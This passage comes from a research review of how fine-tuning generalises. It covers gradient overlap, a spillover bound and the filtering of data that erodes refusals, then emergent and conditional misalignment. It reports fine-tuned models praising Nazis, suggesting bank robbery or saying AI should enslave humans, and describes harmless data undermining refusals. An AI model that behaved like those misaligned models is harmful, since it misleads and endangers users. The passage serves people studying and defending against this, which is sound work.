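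Unlike cosine similarity, k can differ between the two directions. Suppose the first model knows the other language poorly, so that B is (0.5, 0, 1) while A is still (3, 1, 0). Training on A then moves B by 1.5/10 = 0.15 times A's change, but training on B moves A by 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 times B's change. Knowledge edits follow this pattern, since edits in other languages carried over to English much better than the reverse. The factor α in the formula for those edits has the same form as k, with keys in place of gradients. Refusals show the opposite pattern, with English the best training language and Latvian the worst. One small step in a linear model may be too simple to describe refusal training.

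### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues extend this reasoning from one step on one example to a whole fine-tune on several. For a model with one output, their measure of spillover is

spillover = ½ E( (f(z; θ̂) − f(z; θ₀))² )

where θ₀ and θ̂ are the weights before and after fine-tuning and E is the average over test inputs z.

Gradient descent builds up its weight change from multiples of the training examples' gradients. The set of all weight changes of this form, using the gradients at the start, is the fine-tuning tangent space. With 32 training examples it has at most 32 dimensions, however many weights the model has. Moving the weights by v changes the output on z by about ∇f(z) · v, and the tangent-space overlap γ is the least that any such move can disturb the test outputs:

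γ² = min E( (∇f(z) · v)² ), over all v of length 1 in the tangent space

If γ is zero, at least one direction in the space leaves the test outputs alone. If γ is large, every direction disturbs them. The theorem then gives a minimum for the spillover:

spillover ≥ c · (γ ‖r₀‖ / σ)²

Here ‖r₀‖ is the size of the model's errors on the training examples before fine-tuning, σ is the most that a weight change of length 1 can alter the training outputs, and c is a constant. In words, if the overlap is high and the initial errors are large, correcting them has to change the test outputs a lot.

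For a linear model the proof takes three steps:

1. A weight change of length 1 alters the training outputs by at most σ, so removing errors of size ‖r₀‖ takes a weight change Δ of length at least ‖r₀‖/σ.
2. Gradient descent never leaves the tangent space, so Δ lies inside it.
3. By the definition of γ, a change of length ‖Δ‖ in that space alters the test outputs by an average square of at least γ²‖Δ‖². Half of this is at least ½(γ‖r₀‖/σ)².

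In the three-feature example, suppose the model trains on A until the output has risen by 1, and B is the only test input. Then γ² = 81/10, σ² = 10 and the bound is ½ × 0.81, which equals the spillover from a change of 0.9 in B. The bound is exact here because a single training example allows only one direction. Each extra example adds directions to the tangent space, and one of these may hardly affect the test outputs, so the bound gets weaker as the dataset grows.

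In a non-linear model, the gradients change as the weights move, so the fine-tune drifts slightly out of its original tangent space and the outputs don't change in exact proportion to the change in the weights. Awasthi and colleagues show that both effects are minor if the weights stay close to their starting values. Their proof assumes squared loss, plain gradient descent, few training examples with clearly distinct gradients, gradients that vary smoothly, and initial errors small enough to keep the weights from moving far. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO use other losses, so the theorem doesn't directly cover refusal training.

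The theorem shows that a small weight change doesn't necessarily keep a fine-tune local, contrary to a common assumption. Even the smallest change that fits the training examples may lie in a direction that affects other inputs. But the theorem is useful only as a warning, because a low γ doesn't guarantee that other outputs will stay the same. The fine-tune may not take the least disruptive direction available.

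### Distance against overlap in small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data, using a linear model and small networks, one with a single attention layer. Each input was a sequence of five 80-dimensional vectors. They first trained the models on 5,000 inputs from two populations, with labels generated by a random network. They then changed the labels of 8 to 100 inputs from the first population, fine-tuned the models on those inputs, and measured the change on 1,000 new inputs from the second. They averaged each result over 40 trials.

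One experiment used two populations, each lying close to its own six-dimensional subspace, and varied the number of directions the subspaces shared from zero to six. With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six in the linear model, and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention network. The calculated tangent-space overlap also rose, as the theory predicts. However, populations that share more directions also look more alike, so the surface-similarity hypothesis would predict the same result.

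Another experiment separates the two predictors. Both populations have the same centre, but the second has c times the variance of the first, with c ranging from 1 to 80. The average squared distance between a vector from one population and a vector from the other is c + 1, so it rises from 2 to 81. Spillover also rose in both models, contrary to the prediction that it falls with distance. The reason can be seen in the linear model, where the output on z changes by Δ · z, so the same weight change has a larger effect on a larger input.

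This is good evidence that straight-line distance can fail as a predictor, but weaker evidence about text. The more distant inputs differ mainly in magnitude, so they would be barely any farther away under a measure that ignores magnitude, such as cosine distance. Changing a text's script or encoding doesn't obviously correspond to increasing an input's magnitude.

Awasthi and colleagues also penalized movement away from the original weights. In the attention network, with 100 fine-tuning examples, the penalty greatly reduced the movement, but spillover was still large when the overlap was high.

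They acknowledge that real language models need a more detailed study. Even a single attention layer is far simpler than the models in earlier sections. Calculating γ also requires the gradient for every training example and for a sample of test inputs. Outsiders can't obtain these gradients for a closed model, and calculating them for an open model with billions of weights takes a lot of compute.

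### Gradients and edited facts

Cosine similarity between two gradients is easier to calculate than γ. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the similarity between the gradients of two related facts with how well an edit to one carries over to the other. For example, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should also change its answer about which language he speaks. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, edited with ROME and MEMIT, the correlation was as high as 0.85. The results fall into two clusters, probably successful and unsuccessful edits, so some of that correlation may come from the gap between the clusters.

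Gradient similarity also predicted a mistaken generalization. The gradients for "is a citizen of" and "is not a citizen of" were very similar, and the edited models completed both with "Syria". In the bilingual model Baichuan, gradient similarity between Chinese and English was close to zero, and edits mostly failed to carry over between the two languages. Surface similarity would have predicted both results, because the negated sentence differs by one word and the Chinese one shares almost no tokens with the English. These cases therefore don't show that gradients predict better than surface similarity.

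Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in the answer's probability for facts that an edit should leave alone. They take this as confirmation that the measure is relevant only where an edit should spread. But a developer worried about side effects needs to predict changes to the facts that should stay the same, and gradient similarity didn't predict those.

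### Finding the examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can erode a model's refusals, and gradients can help identify which examples cause this. In 2024, He and colleagues selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples and differed from those of safe ones. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on them raised attack success above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Lists, bullet points and mathematics questions were overrepresented among the 100, though none of these looks like a harmful request.

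Reddy and colleagues applied the idea to Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They used a small, unmodified model, Qwen3 0.6B, to calculate a compressed gradient for each example from the model's last four blocks of layers, which took about an hour on eight processors. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of a set of unsafe responses, and trained other models on the rest. For comparison, they instead removed the 20% whose content a language model judged least safe. The table shows the success rate of an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request.

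| Model trained | All examples | Filtered by content | Filtered by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

This is better evidence than a correlation, because Reddy and colleagues measured the overlap before training, and removing examples based on it changed the result. The gradients also came from a different model than the ones they trained. But removing 40% of the examples instead of 20% brought Llama's rate back up to 39%, so the ranking is useful mainly near the top.

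The gradient filter removed between 7.9% and 19.4% of the examples in three similar-looking sets of mathematics problems, while the content filter removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each. The gradient filter also removed about 40% of the examples in two safety datasets, including a plain refusal of a harmful request. Evidently, an example can have a gradient that overlaps with those of unsafe responses without teaching a model to be unsafe.

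Language also seems to affect what the filter removes. In two multilingual parts of Tulu 3, it removed English examples at 1.46 and 1.73 times the average rate. Reddy and colleagues suggest the dataset's cleanness may explain this. Another possibility is that the unsafe responses are mostly in English, so the English examples overlap with them partly because of their form, as A and C do in the three-feature example.

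### Damage without much overlap

Avoiding overlapping examples protects refusals only partly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples, chosen either at random or, using two published methods, for having the least gradient conflict with safety. Before fine-tuning, attack success was 6.2% in the original chat model and zero in two versions with extra safety training.

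| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The low-conflict examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons, but they still raised attack success above 50% every time. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it. This result doesn't disprove the first-order rule, because even the lowest overlap in a dataset may be well above zero. All 100 examples teach the model to answer what it is asked, and that alone could weaken refusals. Still, developers can't treat a low rank as a sign that an example is safe.

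The training method can matter more than the choice of examples. When Guo and colleagues trained on 100 harmless examples, the original model's attack success was about 75% if they updated all the weights, but 2.4% if they trained a low-rank adapter instead. With 5,000 examples, the adapter's figure rose to 44.8%. A forecast based on gradients would have to use the weights the developer plans to train and account for how far training will move them.

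Most of the damage seems to happen late in the model's computation. Replacing the damaged model's final-layer activation with the one from before fine-tuning restored 96.9% of the gap between refusing and complying. Ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to zero. Both results suggest the model can still detect harmful requests but no longer refuses them.

### Overlap that changes during training

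Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a theoretical reason why gradient overlap at the start of training can fail to predict later damage. Refusals may depend on a few directions in weight space, and the first steps of harmless training may be almost at right angles to them. But the gradient turns as the weights change. If it turns towards the sensitive directions, movement along them grows with the square of training time, and the loss of safety grows with at least the fourth power. Twice as much training would then do about 16 times the damage. They prove this for the early part of training, in a model that starts with ideal safety behaviour. Their experiments don't measure the turning because they consider it to require too much computation in practice.

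Springer and colleagues measure an overlap score, Δθᵀ F Δθ, where Δθ is the change in weights and F summarizes the gradients for 100 safe responses. The score estimates the average squared change in the log-probability of those responses, much as step 3 of the spillover proof does for test outputs. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and compared the score with how harmful the models became, rated on a scale from 1 to 5.

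With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated dangerous datasets from benign ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, three benign sets left average harm at 1.4 to 1.8, while bad medical advice and risky financial advice raised it to 3.7 and 3.8 and had clearly higher overlap scores. The exception was a set of 100 harmless examples that He et al.'s method had picked as risky. This set raised harm to 3.7, but its overlap score resembled a benign set's. In Qwen3 1.7B, even 100 ordinary mathematics problems raised harm to 3.4. For low-rank adapters, which narrow fine-tunes often use, the score had no clear relationship with harm.

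The score also depends on the weight change from a finished fine-tune, so a developer can use it to decide which trained models to test first, but not to predict before training how a model will generalize.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether timing matters for emergent misalignment by comparing gradients before and after fine-tuning. They compared the gradients of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code with those of harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The answers came from models already misaligned by training on the insecure code. If the gradients carried no information, a random insecure example would be more similar to the harmful answers than a random secure one in 50% of comparisons. In the misaligned models, the figure was 60.4% for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model, so gradients can connect texts that have almost nothing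 in common on the surface. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 55.2% and 43.1%, so a developer who checked the original Mistral model would have found the secure code slightly closer to the harmful answers.

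## Emergent misalignment: spread to prompts that look nothing alike

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The examples didn't mention the flaws and had nothing to do with politics, health or the future of AI. But when the researchers asked the model everyday questions, it sometimes praised Nazis, recommended dangerous cures for boredom or said that AI should enslave humans. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment (EM).

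The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two control experiments. A model trained on the same requests with secure answers showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the insecure answers after the researchers rewrote the requests to ask for insecure code for educational purposes.

Emergent misalignment is the hardest case for the second premise of the surface-similarity hypothesis, that a fine-tune spreads less to prompts further from its training data. A request for a function that copies a file and the remark "I'm bored" have little in common beyond being short English messages in the same chat template. Any surface distance would put "I'm bored" much further from the training requests than other programming requests are, so if the premise held, the fine-tune should mostly have affected code.

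The premise allows for some misalignment on distant prompts, and the effect did weaken somewhat with distance. Misalignment was more common when the model had to answer in code format. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines this dependence on format further, and the next section covers it. The control with educational requests is harder to reconcile with the premise. Adding an educational purpose to the programming requests stopped the spread, even though it barely changes their distance from a prompt like "I'm bored".

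Before publication, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible findings would be, and the researchers rated the actual findings as highly surprising. The survey didn't test a distance measure, but it does suggest that an informal sense of which tasks are alike is also a poor guide to how a fine-tune will generalize.

The same training data also affects models differently, which no distance between texts can explain. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, while GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked it for code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that a model's size and initial alignment predict how susceptible it is, and that better-aligned models lose more alignment (a correlation of −0.60). Part of that correlation is automatic,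 because a model that starts with a higher score can drop further.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any one area, but not after fine-tuning on correct ones. For example, when a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The results were similar in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so EM isn't simply a loss of refusals.

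Wang and colleagues also found that one feature in GPT-4o's activations, which they call a toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuning on bad car advice may therefore have similar effects because both strengthen this feature.

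### Why training favours the broad solution

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models trained only on bad medical advice become misaligned on other subjects too, when they could in principle learn just to give bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning produced bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Misalignment still spread when they mixed in good advice on other subjects until only a sixth of the examples were bad. Adding enough good advice to eliminate the spread left a model that gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

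They obtained a narrow model by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on bad medical advice + λD

Here D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the original and fine-tuned models on similar questions about other subjects, and λ sets the weight on D. With a large λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, so a narrow solution exists even though ordinary training doesn't produce it.

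Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the activations, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. They measured efficiency by scaling each trained weight change by a range of factors and recording the loss on the medical examples. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller weight change, and its loss was still lower when each solution was scaled to its best size.

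They measured stability in two ways. In the first, they mixed noise into the trained weights:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here x is the trained weight change, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. In the second, they removed the penalty from a model that had already learned the narrow solution and continued training, and the model became generally misaligned.

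A model that gives bad answers to everything may have lower loss because it doesn't have to classify each question as medical or not, as a narrow model does. This explanation is untested. Suppose the narrow model misclassifies one training question in 100, perhaps one about jaw pain that could be dental, and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5. Its loss on that question rises by log(500), or about 6.2, which adds 0.06 to the average.

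The training loss doesn't penalize a general change in the model, so if such a change is the easiest way to fit the examples, it can affect other prompts however different they look. This is a better explanation of why misalignment spreads than of which prompts it affects.

Zhang and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules, looking for a less harmful solution. No run was much better aligned than another with a similar or higher training loss. In most experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They tried only a few schedules on one dataset, but the result is what one would expect if the general solution is easier to reach.

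However, there may be more than one general solution. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same direction for misalignment in their activations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, confirmed this for medical and financial advice in Olmo 3.1 32B, where the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. So two fine-tunes can cause broad misalignment through different internal changes.

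### Three topics and four tasks

Most tests of EM vary the topic of the prompts but not the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) varies both, crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarizing a passage). Each of the 12 combinations has 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts, and each prompt has an aligned and a misaligned answer.

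For each of three models, they trained one copy on the misaligned answers in each of the 12 combinations and tested every copy on all 12. A response counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. The table shows the average rate of misaligned responses after training on each task, across all topics and test combinations.

| Model | Advice | Tutoring | Critique | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
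| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6% | 69.4% | 56.7% | 22.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.3% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 24.2% |

The training topic hardly mattered by comparison. Olmo's average was 46.1% after training on medicine, 45.5% on sports and 47.9% on finance.

These averages show which tasks spread misalignment most, but not whether it spreads more to similar prompts. Askin and colleagues report that, in all three models, the misalignment rate was usually highest when the test task matched the training task, while changing the topic made less difference. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because the model can tell the user what to do in both.

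The paper's appendix gives some individual rates for a related experiment using distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's output probabilities. The teachers were Qwen3 14B models, each misaligned on one combination, and the students learned from them on responses that a filter had judged harmless. The students still became misaligned, in patterns that mostly followed their teachers'.

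| Teacher trained on | Medical tutoring | Finance tutoring | Medical advice | Sports summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 45.2% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| Finance tutoring | 53.0% | 61.3% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| Medical advice | 44.2% | 28.0% | 87.5% | 4.5% |
| Sports summarization | 8.5% | 10.5% | 22.2% | 24.5% |

The results on medical tutoring don't show that matching the task helps, because tutoring spreads more than advice in general. On medical tutoring, a teacher with the same task (finance tutoring) produced a rate of 53.0%, and one with the same topic (medical advice) produced 44.2%. Over all test combinations, the Qwen students averaged 56.8% with tutoring teachers and 45.3% with advice teachers, a bigger gap than on medical tutoring alone.

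A similar comparison in Llama is more convincing. The student's rate on finance advice was 63.5% with a medical-advice teacher and 46.0% with a finance-critique teacher, although advice and critique teachers differed by only about 5 points on average.

Topic also has an effect. In Qwen, the rate on medical advice was 18 points higher with a medical-tutoring teacher than with a finance-tutoring one. The results also depend on direction. Going from medical tutoring to medical advice gives 74.8%, but the reverse gives 44.2%. A symmetric distance can't predict that difference.

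Some of this lopsidedness may come from the test prompts. An open question about a risky decision leaves more room for a coherent harmful answer than a passage to summarize does. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room 240 prompts on 29 topics left for such an answer (low, medium or high). After fine-tuning, prompts with more room generally had higher rates of misalignment. Like the drift baseline, these ratings don't depend on the training data.

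Summarization may also look weaker because its training examples were milder. Askin and colleagues selected those examples using a looser standard of misalignment, since the stricter one missed summaries that merely dropped important warnings.

### The same pattern in an artificial language

Natural topics and tasks are hard to vary independently, so Askin and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Each prompt is a sequence of three to six "steps", and each step appears as a short string of tokens that can vary between occurrences. The domain, which plays the role of a topic, determines which steps can occur and in what order. The task determines which of the steps the model should output.

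Every task has two versions, arbitrarily labelled aligned and misaligned. In one task, the aligned answer is the last step and the misaligned answer is the first. The model learned the aligned version of every task in every domain. Askin and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the misaligned version of one task in one domain.

The table shows the increase in misaligned answers, with the range over five domains.

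| Task | Aligned answer | Misaligned answer | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained task | First step that occurs once | First step that repeats | 84 to 93 |
| Frequency | Most frequent step | Least frequent step | 59 to 78 |
| Position | Last step | First step | 28 to 39 |
| Majority | Step that makes up over half the sequence | First other step | About 0 |

The domain had little effect, even though one of the five domains had almost nothing in common with the training domain. In a second artificial language, the researchers gradually varied how similar the domains and tasks were. Misalignment spread further when either was more similar, but task similarity had the larger effect.

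Askin and colleagues say misalignment spread to the frequency and position tasks because these tasks share a reliance on counts or positions. But the majority task also requires counting, and misalignment didn't spread to it. So it may be hard to judge in advance which tasks a model will treat as similar.

Across six tasks, misalignment also spread further to other domains when the model had been more accurate on the task before the fine-tune. The relationship was weaker after accounting for how misaligned the model became in the training domain, and six tasks is a small sample. One possible explanation is that a model handles a well-learned task the same way in every domain, so a change in one domain affects the others.

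For the hardest task in the second language, misalignment outside the trained combination rose from about 7% to 15% when the researchers raised the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%. For the easiest task, misalignment stayed between 15% and 18%. These experiments used a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 and answers with no harmful meaning, so they are better evidence about how changes spread in general than about harmful behaviour in large models.

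### Is a task a surface property?

The grid may partly support the surface-similarity hypothesis if prompts for different tasks look different. Advice prompts describe a personal situation and ask "should I…", while tutoring prompts ask for an explanation. Critique prompts include a draft or a forum post, and summarization prompts quote a passage of three to six sentences. Two tutoring prompts on different topics therefore have similar wording and layout, whereas two medical prompts for different tasks share medical vocabulary instead.

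Whether surface distance predicts the result depends on which of these features it measures. A distance based on prompt length and opening words would probably group the prompts by task, and one based on rarer words would group them by topic. The first fits the grid better, but a researcher could easily choose it after seeing the results. The first premise has the same weakness here as it does with languages, where different measures rank the same pairs differently.

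Li and colleagues tested format more directly by rewriting training examples while keeping their content. For example, they turned a question about blood donation into a request for a function that returns the same bad advice. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average with examples in code format than with examples written as advice or conversation. The test questions are conversational, so training data that looked more like them caused more misalignment. This is the best evidence for a surface effect in emergent misalignment, although writing a function is also a different task from giving advice.

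The artificial language has a similar problem, because every prompt begins with tokens that identify its task. Prompts with the same task therefore share a surface cue, whatever their domain. But this cue can't explain why misalignment spread by 59 to 78 points to the frequency task, whose prompts begin with different tokens, so some of the spread between tasks must come from what the model computes.

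A cleaner experiment with natural language would vary wording independently of task. For instance, researchers could phrase requests for advice as tutoring questions and add quoted passages of equal length to every prompt. If misalignment still depended on the task, the evidence that a shared task predicts where it spreads would be much stronger.

### Forecasting which prompts will change

Activations from before the fine-tune can predict some of the differences between prompts. Li and colleagues ran the training prompts through each original model and averaged their activations at a middle layer. They then measured the cosine distance from this average to each of 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They chose prompts that could be answered harmfully.

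After fine-tuning, answers were less harmful on prompts further from the training data, across 12 combinations of model and training dataset. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. This matches the decline with distance in the second premise, but the distance is measured inside the model.

The correlation overstates how well the method predicts individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts before calculating it. They also reported the result from the best layer for each model, though many other layers showed the same trend. With the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which could explain some of the result. This wasn't a clear problem with insecure code.

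The same distance failed to predict how harmful the answers were when the meaning of a prompt stayed the same. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight questions. This changed the answers greatly. Harmfulness scores for a single question spanned an average of 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on which of four models was tested. But the correlation between activation distance and harmfulness was only −0.06 to −0.12 in the three models where it was measured. For paraphrases, it ranged from −0.23 to 0.07.

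Adding a token barely changes a prompt's appearance, so a surface distance would predict almost no change in behaviour. Li and colleagues got better predictions, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, by fitting a direction in the activations to the harmfulness scores of other prompts. This method requires scores from the fine-tuned model, so it can't be used to forecast behaviour before training.

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict scores for individual questions. They used 320 questions about harmful subjects and 1,414 ordinary user questions, and sampled 50 or 100 answers to each. For every question, they measured how strongly the original model's activations pointed along 150 random directions. They then fitted a regression from these measurements to the fine-tuned model's scores and tested it on held-out questions.

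The predictions accounted for about 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, or correlations of roughly 0.45 to 0.7. Like the fitted direction, this method requires training the model and scoring some of its answers first. It can then help find other risky questions, but it hasn't been shown to predict the effects of a new training dataset.

Models seem to answer some questions badly whatever their training data. On both large question sets, the pretrained model's scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the misaligned models. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the questions alone don't determine the scores, because different harmful datasets had noticeably different effects on them.

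Both approaches are more promising than the gradient comparison by Reddy and colleagues, which showed a clear link between insecure code and harmful answers only after the models were misaligned. But neither study's main analysis compares activations with a surface measure such as token overlap, so it isn't clear how much looking inside the model adds.

### Realignment and the length of answers

Further training on good answers can reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by insecure code. Askin and colleagues trained each misaligned model from their grid on the aligned answers from each of the 12 combinations in turn. Most combinations reduced misalignment to nearly zero on a broad set of prompts, whichever task had caused it.

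This counts against the third premise, that spread falls with distance in the same way for every behaviour. The aligned and misaligned answers are to the same prompts, so the distances are identical. Yet the task strongly affected how far misalignment spread and hardly affected how far realignment did. One reason could be that these models already had extensive safety training, and a few good examples might restore its effects.

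The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the misalignment rate can't fall below zero. If 200 aligned examples are enough, 4,100 may eliminate misalignment even where realignment spreads weakly. Training on smaller amounts of aligned data would show whether some combinations need fewer examples than others.

Answer length can also distort the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of risky training and so seemed to have become resistant to misalignment.

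Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky training could misalign the model again. They write in their summary that rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but in describing the length-matched results they still report realignment soon after the change of data. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt the lasting resistance, but weaker reason to doubt that realignment works.

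The evidence comes from one model, mainly one dataset and eight test questions. Still, answer length is a surface property that distances between prompts don't measure. Anyone comparing how well two behaviours spread should first check that the training answers are about the same length.

### No tests across languages

No published study appears to have tested how EM spreads from one language to another. A simple test would be to train a model on insecure code or bad medical advice with English prompts, then ask it the same everyday questions in languages such as German, Hindi and Latvian. Repeating the training in each language would produce a transfer matrix like the one for refusals.

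The toxic-persona explanation suggests that misalignment would spread widely, as long as the feature responds to the same meaning in different languages. Detoxification seemed to work this way in a small model, but edited facts often failed to carry over from one language to another, so it isn't safe to assume that misalignment would spread this way.

Soligo and colleagues found that training repeatedly on a handful of bad medical answers could keep misalignment narrow, but in some cases all of the model's misaligned answers were in Mandarin. A test that scores only English answers, or counts a switch of language as incoherent, could miss this kind of spread.

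## When surface cues switch a learned behaviour on

Emergent misalignment can appear on prompts that look nothing like the training data, but some models show it only when the prompt contains a cue from that data. These models answer ordinary questions safely, then give harmful answers to the same questions when the cue is added. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and it is the best evidence that surface similarity can predict where a learned behaviour will spread.

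### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

*Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat, in which GPT-4.1 had answered everyday requests helpfully. It then tested the models on eight standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", each asked with and without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) telling the model to write its answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

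| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The coding prompt makes a question look more like the training requests on almost any surface measure. The second premise of the surface-similarity hypothesis, that a behaviour spreads less to prompts less similar to the training requests, therefore correctly predicts the direction of the effect. The strength of the cue also matters, since putting the question inside a code template generally had a larger effect than noting that the user was a professional Python programmer.

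The format also raises the rate of misaligned answers in GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, from 20% to 65%. With chat mixed into the training data, the rate starts near zero instead. Mixing in chat therefore removed the misalignment that appears without the format but left much of the misalignment that appears with it.

### Why harmless examples make the cue matter

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit harmful examples either by changing its behaviour everywhere or by changing it only in contexts like those of the examples. Harmless chat works against the first but not the second.

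The three-feature linear model used earlier for gradient overlap can also illustrate this. The first feature is now what all requests to the assistant have in common, the second is code format, and the third is chat format. The output is how misaligned the answer is. A harmful coding example is A = (3, 1, 0), and a harmless chat example is B = (3, 0, 1).

As before, training on A alone until its output rises by 1 also raises the output on B by 0.9, which here corresponds to ordinary emergent misalignment. The weights are then (0.3, 0.1, 0). If the training data also include B with good answers, the output on B has to stay at zero. The weights are again a combination of the training examples, aA + bB, so a and b must satisfy

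10a + 9b = 1 (the output on A is 1)

9a + 10b = 0 (the output on B is 0)

The solution is a = 10/19 and b = −9/19, which gives weights of about (0.16, 0.53, −0.47). The last column of the next table shows a third case, where the model trains on A and then on B until its output on B returns to zero. This gives weights of (0.03, 0.1, −0.09).

| Prompt | Features | A only | A and B mixed | A first, then B |
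|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding request | (3, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Chat question | (3, 0, 1) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat question with a code cue | (3, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Mixing in chat examples roughly halves the weight on the shared feature and multiplies the weight on code format by five. On this account, surface form predicts where the behaviour spreads based on the features that separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones in the training mix, and other differences in appearance matter much less.

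The solution for mixed training doesn't depend on the proportions, as long as training continues until the model fits both kinds of example. Two results are consistent with this. Mixing in 10% chat data removed nearly all misalignment on ordinary questions, and GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the coding prompt hardly changed between 20% and 90% insecure code. GPT-4.1's rate rose more, which is less consistent with it.

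The model also predicts that training on chat afterwards leaves a weaker cue than mixing does. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 chat examples, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. This was about ten times the rate without the prompt, but far below the 22.3% from the 20% mix. The comparison is loose, since the amounts of data differed, and the outputs in the table aren't percentages of misaligned answers.

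### A cue that is a topic

If the feature that separates harmful from harmless examples is what matters, it shouldn't have to be a format. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with harmful and harmless recipes that had the same layout. Every recipe for fish or seafood contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves, and every other recipe was safe.

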